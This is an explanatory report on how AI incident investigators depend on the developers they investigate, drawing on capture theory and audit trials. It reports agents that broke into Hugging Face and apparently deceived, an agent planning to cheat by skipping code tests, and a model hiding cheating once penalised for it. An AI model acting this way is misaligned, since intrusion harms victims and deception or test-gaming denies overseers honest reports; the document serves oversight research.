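# How far AI incident investigators depend on the developers they investigate

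## What an AI incident investigator needs from the developer

An AI incident investigator works out what an AI system did in a harmful or unauthorised event, and why. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies that definition to agents, which are AI systems that work towards a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and that choose their own next step. Agents have made this work urgent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

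Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. When one of their systems does harm, an outside investigator has to get most of the evidence from the company under investigation. It is far from obvious that the investigator can then reach and publish an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion against that company's interest.

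### From first report to published finding

Suppose a payroll firm for small businesses finds that someone has logged in with a stolen password, copied several thousand files and altered a few. The firm's server records show when the intruder arrived, from which internet addresses, and which files it opened. The addresses lead to a data centre that a frontier developer rents. Two days later, the developer confirms that agents in one of its internal tests were responsible and invites in an outside investigator.

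The payroll firm's records cannot show what task the agents had, where they found the password, or what else they did that week. That information is in the developer's logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates: the instructions that went in, the model's responses, its calls to tools, what the tools returned, and details such as times and error codes. The log of a single agent's run is a transcript. Perhaps forty of the twenty thousand agents that ran that week took part in the payroll intrusion, and only the developer can search all twenty thousand transcripts. If it searches only for transcripts that mention the payroll firm, it will miss an agent that found the password somewhere else and passed it on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning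 and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research the risks of advanced AI. They could not pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked OpenAI for datasets, which it supplied.

A transcript may also contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text written before it acts or answers. This is often the best clue to motive. The payroll agent's actions show that it used the password, and its chain of thought might show whether it mistook the password for one its operators had provided or recognised it as stolen and used it anyway. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought clearly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But developers seldom share raw chains of thought outside the company. Contributions to public incident databases are voluntary and,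 as Ezell and colleagues note, usually omit such sensitive material.

Even a damning chain of thought may not establish why a model acted badly, and the action alone reveals very little. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post that calls the follow-up work "model forensics", claims that researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have largely found benign explanations. The natural check is to rerun the same model in the same situation with one detail changed. An investigator could tell the payroll agent explicitly that the password belongs to somebody else, then count how often it still logs in. The investigator needs access to the model to do this, and developers often run internal tests on models they don't offer to the public. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted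 the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, require even deeper access. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and it computes further numbers each time it turns an input into an output. A researcher can train a small detector on those intermediate numbers, for example to detect whether the model is treating its situation as a test, or can alter them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For either method, the investigator needs the weights or a system that the developer has opened up, because sending text to the model and reading its replies does not give access to the intermediate numbers.

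The investigator also needs to know what caused the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues separate the causes of an incident into system factors (training data, training methods, standing instructions, the software around the model), contextual factors such as an ambiguous task or a malicious web page, and cognitive errors in the agent's own handling of the task. Outsiders can sometimes see the contextual factors, but the system factors are recorded almost entirely in the developer's files. System factors also affect how the investigator should interpret all the other evidence. For example, Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide the bad behaviour. Having the files does not guarantee an answer. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis, that several changes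 which looked good separately had done harm together. An outsider without the training records could not have formed even that hypothesis.

Investigators need computers as well as people to read the evidence. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need fifty hours to read a million tokens, and more than thirty working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on an OpenAI model, with credits and processing capacity from OpenAI. That model had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

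The help of the developer's employees is the hardest thing to replace. Investigators need them to explain what a field in the log means, why a transcript breaks off, and which runs the search left out. In the OpenAI case, the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators developed a way to estimate those times and checked it against twenty exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. Hostile or busy employees could have stalled this work even if OpenAI had withheld no documents.

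The final step is the report on the payroll intrusion. The developer will want to read the draft, and it has some legitimate reasons, because a careless report can reveal trade secrets, personal data or a security hole that is still open. It may hold a redaction right, which lets it remove material before publication under the terms of a contract. It can also publish its own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's 37-page post-mortem, published the same day as the 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's version beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

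### Staff, tools and cooperation

An AI incident investigator depends on the developer for staff, tools and cooperation. The investigator needs people who understand frontier models and their records, whether they are the developer's current employees or specialists who learned the work at a frontier AI company. The investigator also needs models, computing capacity and analysis software to read the evidence. Finally, the investigator needs the developer's consent to enter, to see a further dataset, to return for another two days, and to publish.

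A remedy for one of these needs may do nothing for the others. A court can order a company to hand over transcripts, which deals with a refusal to cooperate. But the prosecutor who receives them may still have nobody who can interpret them and no means of processing them except a model rented from the company under investigation or one of its competitors.

### Independent in what respect?

An investigation can be independent of the developer in four ways. It has financial independence if the developer did not pay for it, which is often what people mean when they call an investigation independent. It has independence of access if the investigator can get the evidence without the developer's permission. It has independence of judgement if the investigator's conclusions are based on the evidence and not distorted by pressure, gratitude or worry about future work. It has independence of publication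 if the investigator decides what the public gets to read, and when.

The OpenAI investigation was independent to very different degrees in its funding, access, publication and judgement. METR took no payment from OpenAI and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly for investigating incidents. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. It had access because OpenAI invited it. The two sides agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the engagement at a high level. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, but the investigators stated at the top of the report whether they thought anything important had gone unexplained. Judgement is the hardest of the four to assess from outside. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage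 developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

Other investigators have a different mix of access, funding and freedom to publish. A security firm hired by the developer may see more than any nonprofit does, but the developer pays the firm and usually owns the report. An academic who works from press coverage and public databases can write freely about the payroll intrusion but will know very little about it. A state attorney general has public money, can demand documents and can publish through the courts, but may need an expert to interpret the documents. One reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the federal board that investigates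 American plane crashes. A developer could grant either the access or the independence without the other.

### Which way the developer's interest runs

People often worry that a developer will play down an incident. The company in the payroll case faces a possible lawsuit, nervous customers and perhaps a regulator. It would rather the investigator find that a test was badly configured than that its model recognised a stolen password and used it anyway, and that the problem was limited to forty agents on one weekend rather than part of a pattern going back months.

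A developer can also benefit from a frightening account of an incident. If the payroll agents look like the first of a new class of weapon, their developer owns that weapon and has the best claim to know how to defend against it. Confirming or exaggerating the emergency might bring it government contracts, protection from competitors, or rules that suit it. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) treats the alarm of AI executives as unusually credible because industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the regulation would hurt the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of frontier AI, would as introduced stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in audits, incident reporting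 and risk transparency. A company that expects fifty sets of state rules might welcome a scare that sped up the passage of such a law. This is an argument from incentives. It does not show that the executives are insincere, and no proven case of an exaggerated incident supports it.

A government that wants a pretext for emergency powers may also have an interest in alarm. The AI Kill Switch Act, another pending House bill in Broadband Breakfast's account, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a reported incident, so that decision could depend heavily on who established what the system had done. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) records that the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, that members of both parties demanded to know the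 legal basis, and that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month. The episode shows how much a government can do before anyone outside it has examined its grounds, though the account does not show that anyone invented a danger.

An investigator may find that an incident was worse than the developer admitted, or that the developer exaggerated an emergency that did not happen as described. Both findings require access to the same logs, models and staff. The investigator's tools can also mislead in either direction. Wijk and colleagues feared that their AI analysts had been too charitable about the agents' deception and had overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

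### Who investigates now

Developers mostly investigate their own AI incidents. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies largely manage the investigation and reporting of their own breaches, which critics regard as a conflict of interest. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR take part by agreement, sometimes as embedded assessors, who work inside a developer's offices or systems. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models and have published on incidents. Developers also hire security firms to trace intrusions. The Hugging Face breach led to the inquiry described in TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, and several attorneys general have expressed interest in looking into it, according to two experts quoted by Common Dreams. The same experts said that no government agency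 had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

In September 2026 the United States had no standing board for AI accidents like the one it has for plane crashes. It still appears to have had none on 1 December, the date of *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though proposals had multiplied. Senator Edward Markey's bill, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, would create a five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to report publicly. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members introduced on 18 November, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers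 Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, this board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority and would need a majority vote to open an investigation. The article mentions rules on access to information but no subpoena power.

President Trump set up an executive branch task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), it has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations, and one of its priorities is how companies should report incidents. Neither the task force nor the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is an accident board, although the caucus's members intend to assess the causes of AI incidents by drawing on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

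Several of these plans would still rely on the industry for knowledge. The BRIDGE AI Act, a companion to the ROOT CAUSE Act, would have CISA recruit AI specialists. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and private companies as the sources of these recruits.

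## Why dependence could change an investigator's findings

Relying on a developer for staff, tools and cooperation could change an investigator's conclusions, although the investigator may still report exactly what it finds. Economists and legal scholars have described several ways this could happen to an overseer, mostly when writing about regulators of banks, railways and power companies. They use the term "capture" for the general process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Their theories differ widely in how much dishonesty they assume, from an industry buying the rules it wants to an honest and careful investigator getting the wrong answer because somebody else picked the evidence.

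### Who writes the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that companies in an industry have more to gain than individual consumers from paying attention to its regulation. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion a year or more, but each consumer lost too little to spend time studying the subject. Refiners had good reason to study it and lobby. Stigler also argued that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to support a successor who is more willing to grant them.

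Stigler's best evidence concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where trucks threatened the railways less because rail journeys were long. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 if it served only one and so didn't compete with the trains. His figures on occupational licensing were much weaker, and he admitted that more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

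Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now widely associated with the idea. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication on regulation and competition, lists what it sees as the article's weaknesses, the first being that Stigler overclaims.

Even a modest version of the theory could mean trouble for AI incident investigation. Developers care a great deal about whether an accident board can demand transcripts, while most voters will never hear of the clause that decides it. We should therefore expect boards to have weak powers and small budgets, which would weaken investigations before they began. Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners who ran regulatory agencies. He wanted to change their political support and reward them for something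 other than serving the industry.

### Paying for silence

Even if the board has good powers and the investigator finds something, the investigator could conceal it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models this possibility with a firm, an agency that oversees it, and a Congress that relies on the agency for information. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. If they are low and Congress doesn't know, the firm can pass for a high-cost one and keep the difference as extra profit. The agency sometimes discovers the truth, and the firm knows when it has. The agency can then show Congress the evidence or claim that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence.

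A low-cost firm will compensate the agency for that silence. It can do so without cash, by offering later jobs or friendship, or by refraining from public criticism. These benefits are an inefficient form of payment, so one worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is positive. If silence is worth R to the firm, it can offer the agency benefits worth at most R/(1 + λ), and Congress must reward the agency by at least that amount for reporting. If R is $900,000 and λ is 0.5, the reward must be at least $600,000.

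In the model, Congress pays the reward, so the firm never pays a bribe. The threat of capture is still expensive, because Congress has to fund the reward and also weakens the firm's incentives to cut costs. Weaker incentives reduce the profit at stake, and so reduce what the firm would gain from silence. The absence of bribes is therefore little evidence of whether the possibility of bribery has distorted the system.

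The published version, Laffont and Tirole (1991), shows that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress uninformed. In the model, the agency's only discretion is to hide information. A developer could therefore benefit from paying the agency to bury a finding, whereas the victim of a break-in would be paying for a report that the agency already has a reason to deliver. The errors to look for are omissions, which could also exaggerate an emergency, for instance if an investigator left out the transcripts in which agents stopped and asked for permission.

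The model fits AI investigations imperfectly. It assumes that Congress wants the best for the public and pays for evidence, but outside investigators of AI incidents do not generally earn a bonus for each adverse finding. It also assumes that the agency either has evidence or lacks it. That is true of a transcript, but a judgement about why an AI system acted as it did is much more open to interpretation.

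### The price of losing access

A developer can influence an investigator's findings without offering anything if it decides whether to invite the investigator back. Let B be the value to the investigator of publishing an adverse finding, p the chance that publishing it ends the investigator's future access, and F the value of that access. The investigator publishes if B is greater than p × F.

Suppose a nonprofit would give up as much as $300,000 of funding to publish a particular finding. It values access to the developer over the next five years at $1 million, and it thinks publishing has a 40% chance of ending that access. The expected loss is $400,000, which is more than it would give up, so it doesn't publish. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

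| Situation | B | p | F | p × F | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, access by invitation | $300,000 | 40% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Same total access, spread over four developers | $300,000 | 40% | $250,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Law guarantees access to logs and models | $300,000 | 40% | $300,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Public credits developers that tolerate criticism | $300,000 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
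| Funders credit investigators for candour | $500,000 | 40% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | Yes |

Working with four developers helps only if they don't copy each other too often. Suppose the first developer cuts off the investigator's access and each of the other three then does the same with probability q. The expected loss is $100,000 plus $300,000 × q, and the investigator stays silent again once q passes two thirds. The row also assumes that access to one company can replace access to another. That may be true of the investigator's income, but an investigator can't use Anthropic's logs to investigate an incident at OpenAI. If each of the four developers offers something irreplaceable worth $1 million, the investigator has as much to lose from offending any one of them as it had at the start.

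The legal right in the table covers 70% of the value of access. The other 30% comes from employees' help, which a developer can legally withdraw. Even if p then rose to 90%, the expected loss would be $270,000, just low enough that the investigator would still publish.

Investigators can also soften a finding instead of publishing it in full or staying silent. Suppose a milder version keeps $200,000 of the finding's value and carries only a 5% chance of losing access. In the starting case, full publication is worth minus $100,000, silence is worth nothing, and the milder version is worth $150,000. With the legal right of access, full publication is worth $180,000 and the milder version $185,000. The law makes full publication better than silence, but the investigator still does slightly better by softening the finding. In practice, dependence seems more likely to lead to softer wording, or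 to a result being moved to an appendix, than to silence. What Wijk and colleagues admitted about their own judgement calls fits this pattern.

Even an investigator that cares only about public safety will value future access, because its next investigation might prevent something worse. But if it would stay quiet again when faced with the same choice, it cannot count next time's adverse findings in F as a benefit of staying quiet now. F would then include only private advice to the developer and some practice at reading logs, which may be worth something, but probably much less than $1 million.

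### What the hope of a job does

Investigators may also go on to work for the developers they investigate. The usual worry is that people go easy on companies they hope to join, and ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports that American regulators who protected their job prospects elsewhere pursued fewer enforcement actions. However, not all economic theory predicts this leniency.

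Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gave two reasons why the hope of an industry job could make a regulator better. The regulator may study the industry to become employable, and that knowledge improves the regulation. The regulator may also become more aggressive, because catching a company out demonstrates skill to a potential employer. For a young investigator of AI incidents, finding a trick that a developer's own engineers missed might be a strong way to impress that developer.

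Che also argued that a government might gain by tolerating some collusion. A regulator who could profit from a private deal will monitor harder, to have a better chance of finding something to bargain over. The public benefits only if the extra discoveries outweigh those that the deals conceal.

Repeated dealings may also make the overseen party more cooperative. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, studied utilities and their regulators as players who meet repeatedly. If managers and regulators all leave at the same time, firms have very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and revolving doors can help when each side responds to how the other behaved before. By analogy, a developer might share more of its logs with an investigator it trusts and expects to meet again. The investigator could therefore have evidence for adverse findings only because of the same relationship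 that discourages making them.

Another ProMarket article argues that the prospect of higher pay later also draws competent people into public service. If a government barred AI investigators from ever joining a developer, few good candidates might apply.

The disagreement with the usual view is smaller than it looks, because skill helps the investigator find things, while loyalty to a future employer affects what it does with them. Suppose career hopes raise the share of grave behaviours an investigator detects from 50% to 80%, but lower the share of those it publishes from 90% to 60%. The public then learns of 48% of grave behaviours instead of 45%, which is almost no change. Small changes in these guesses could leave the public clearly better or worse informed.

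Che's argument about aggression also depends on companies wanting to hire the most capable investigators, and it fails if they want people who have never embarrassed them. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, accept that closing the revolving door can solve capture, but warn that it wastes expertise and would lead regulators to demand higher salaries. They favour a conditional restriction on later industry jobs, so that skilled regulators do not necessarily lose good careers.

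### Free evidence of lower quality

An overseer can end up serving a firm even without job offers or threats, simply because evidence is expensive. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator that estimates a firm's costs for the government. Producing a good estimate is expensive, and the firm offers a less accurate one for free. The government pays the regulator for handing in an estimate but cannot tell where it came from or how good it is, so the regulator passes on the firm's version and saves the money. The firm gains because a less accurate estimate makes it harder to hold down its profits.

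This theory comes closest to describing what happens when an AI investigator borrows a developer's tools. Suppose an investigator could spend $200,000 on its own software and catch nine in ten of the serious transcripts, or use the developer's software for free and catch six in ten. If the investigator reports only that it searched the transcripts, the free option will look just as good to readers, even though it misses four times as many serious transcripts.

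Agrell and Gautier describe cases from other industries. The US workplace safety agency relied on industry consultants, who estimated that complying with a rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In 2001, Sweden's energy regulator endorsed the electricity industry's voluntary rules on service quality. When parliament demanded independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and the amounts in the industry's version. These cases illustrate but don't test the idea that dependence changes findings, since a regulator might copy an industry's rules because they are good.

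Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. The first is that the firm's information is worse than what the regulator could produce, but a developer's tools for reading its own AI models may be the best available. An investigator would then be right to use them, if it could tell that they were the best. The second is that the government cannot see where the information came from. Wijk and colleagues disclosed their use of an OpenAI model, so readers could at least discount the results.

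The model also gives a reason to fund investigators who can build their own tools, even if they rarely do. The firm gives the regulator its free estimate only because the regulator might otherwise produce a better one. An investigator who could not produce one might not receive the firm's estimate either.

### Seeing things the same way

An investigator can also come to sincerely share the developer's view. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) tries to explain why American bank regulators so often agreed with the banks before 2008. Many regulators seem to have believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak proposes that they were so ready to believe this because people more easily adopt positions from members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

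Group identity, status and relationships can operate separately. Group identity is about whom you count as "us". In 2010, staff of a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, and an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the agency that regulated the bank and kept staff there permanently. Status influences people through admiration. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and a theory backed by Nobel laureates. Relationships matter because people want others to think well of them. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers whose speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only if they often shared shifts.

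Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate and have many social ties to them, where the industry has high status and a social purpose regulators can admire, and where the issues are technically complex. Frontier AI fits that description well. On this theory, an investigator would sincerely find the developer's benign explanation more convincing than an outsider would, even with funding from elsewhere and a legal right to the logs.

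However, the direction of the bias depends on which group the investigator identifies with. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. An AI investigator may identify more with a developer's safety researchers than with its executives. If those researchers are alarmed, the investigator could more easily accept a frightening interpretation.

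Cultural capture is very hard to prove, as Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes and data on whose children attend the same schools are scarce. A regulator under these influences can also give respectable reasons for every decision, and those reasons may be correct. The theory is therefore a poor guide to whether any single report is biased. Kwak suggested remedies including official devil's advocates, recruits from a wider range of backgrounds, and outside review of an agency's evidence, but he doubted that criticism alone would be enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy.

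For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and co-authors (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen raised agenda-setting, nine raised information management, and seven raised cultural capture through status. These counts reflect expert opinion, not measured capture, and they concern laws rather than incident reports. Of the three channels, information management is the most relevant to investigators, because a company that controls the information can mislead them without flattering or intimidating them.

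### When the developer chooses the transcripts

Suppose a developer holds 1,000 transcripts from a week of testing, and in 20 of them an agent knowingly uses a stolen password. The investigator receives 200 of the 1,000 transcripts.

If the investigator draws the 200 at random, it should expect to see about four of the 20 grave transcripts. The chance that it sees none is about 1.1%, which comes from multiplying the chances that each grave transcript in turn falls outside the sample (800/1,000, then 799/999, and so on down to 781/981). Two hundred clean transcripts would therefore be strong evidence against there being as many as 20 grave ones.

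If the developer chose the 200 transcripts, the calculation no longer applies. The developer could hand over as many as 980 transcripts without including a grave one, because that many are harmless.

An investigator can miss grave transcripts even if the developer hides nothing. A search limited to transcripts that name the victim, as in the payroll case, could miss many of them. If each grave transcript has a 10% chance of reaching the investigator instead of 20%, the chance that the investigator sees none of the 20 grave transcripts rises to about 12%. If the figure is 2%, the chance is about 67%. The chance of finding none is also about 12% if software reads a random sample and overlooks half of the grave transcripts in it. A random sample protects the investigator only if it is drawn from a complete list.

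An argument from economics suggests that readers can allow for what a developer withholds. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a seller who knows how good a product is and can withhold evidence but cannot lie. A sceptical buyer treats anything the seller withholds as bad news. Suppose readers know that a developer has 0, 30, 60 or 90 grave transcripts, and think each number equally likely. If all developers stayed silent, readers would guess the average, 45, so a developer with 0 or 30 would do better to open its files. Readers would then know that a silent developer had 60 or 90 and would guess 75, so a developer with 60 would open its files too. Only a developer with 90 would stay silent, and readers would infer that it had 90. On this argument, an investigator who receives 200 selected transcripts out of 1,000 should say so prominently and let readers assume the worst about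 the other 800.

The reply fails when silence has innocent explanations. Suppose half of all developers cannot release their transcripts, perhaps because they contain customers' personal data. Readers can then no longer assume that a silent developer is the worst case. Their best guess is 55 grave transcripts, so developers with 60 or 90 do better by staying silent and citing privacy. The reply also requires readers to know that the other 800 transcripts exist, which they may not if the developer is the only source for the total. And a company facing a lawsuit may prefer readers' suspicion to giving the plaintiffs evidence.

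Milgrom's buyer knows that the seller wants the product to look good, but a developer may want its agents to look either harmless or formidable. The missing 800 transcripts might contain the worst behaviour of the week, or they might show agents giving up and asking for help. A sceptical reader would need to know which impression the developer wanted to give before deciding how to correct for the missing transcripts.

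## Experiments and statistics on auditors, inspectors and revolving doors

AI incident investigations are far too few to test these theories statistically. Researchers have tested the theories on overseers who make thousands of decisions, such as pollution auditors, patent examiners and credit analysts. The best evidence comes from India, where four economists and a state regulator ran a randomised trial.

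### The Gujarat pollution trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

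*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a trial at 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random followed new audit rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The researchers assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

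Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups. The table below is derived from their estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
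| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). Across the two years, these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the use of better audit firms does not explain the result.

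Under the old rules, the auditors understated soot and dust at many plants. They reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The engineers found levels in that range at only 19% of plants, and levels above the limit at 59%. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a safe figure was cheaper than taking a real reading. So not every error favoured the client, as some made clean plants look dirtier than they were.

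The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' own research centre, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

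The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the pollution limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants just above the limit. Other plants therefore had little reason to clean up, even if their auditors became more truthful.

### Which part of the reform worked

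Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so comparing the two groups shows only their combined effect. Measuring each change's effect would have required a separate group of plants for each one, and 473 plants were too few. Some of the changes would probably have failed alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors work. A higher fee without any checks would have let auditors keep the extra money without changing how they audited.

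One clue is that the pollution levels auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the accuracy bonus began in the second year. But the researchers had not randomised the bonus's timing, so another change at that time could have contributed. Another clue is that auditors at plants under the old rules became more accurate once the engineers had recently rechecked their work, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

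Both clues suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, so the trial is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that investigators only need independent funding. Duflo and colleagues also note that it lasted only two years and that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Roughly 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the drop in false compliance shrank from 23 points to 19.

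A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their town's budget. In 2011 the national government replaced this choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had already switched with towns still waiting, assuming the timing was unrelated to how their finances were developing. After the switch, towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. Towns did not cut spending but collected over 20% more in local property tax, apparently because mayors became less tolerant of people who hadn't been paying it.

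This evidence is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat. Vannutelli measured budgets, not the accuracy of audit reports, and Italian auditors advise towns as well as checking them. The reform also set minimum experience requirements for auditors of larger towns. Still, the reform mainly changed who picked the auditor, and it led to an improvement in work that is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

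Despite these gains, the reform was unpopular with those it constrained, and in December 2019 large towns won back the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

### Auditors who go back to the same client

Before the Italian reform, 57% of auditors stayed for a second term, and 31% lived in the town they audited. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or less. Vannutelli found suggestive evidence that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient. Budgets improved more in towns where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and could have been reappointed, than in towns where the auditor was due to leave anyway. The gains came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

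Big brands hire auditors to inspect their suppliers' factories for breaches of a code of conduct, such as unsafe working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied repeat visits by these auditors. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), summarising the results of nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, say that teams reported fewer violations at a factory they had visited before. Teams also reported fewer when they had less experience or training, when all their members were men, and when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit.

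These are counts of what auditors reported, and without a second inspection like the one in Gujarat, nobody can be sure how many violations there were. A returning team might report fewer because the factory had fixed its earlier faults, and suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories. There is less reason to think that badly trained teams visited the best factories, so the result on training looks more like a difference in what auditors noticed or were willing to write down.

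The findings on repeat visits and experience point to conflicting ways of staffing an investigation. A rule of always sending new people would break up cosy relationships, but it would also send people who miss things. The studies suggest choosing an auditor who has long experience elsewhere but is new to this client. Similarly, Vannutelli found in a later version of the Italian study that random assignment brought larger gains when the auditors had more expertise.

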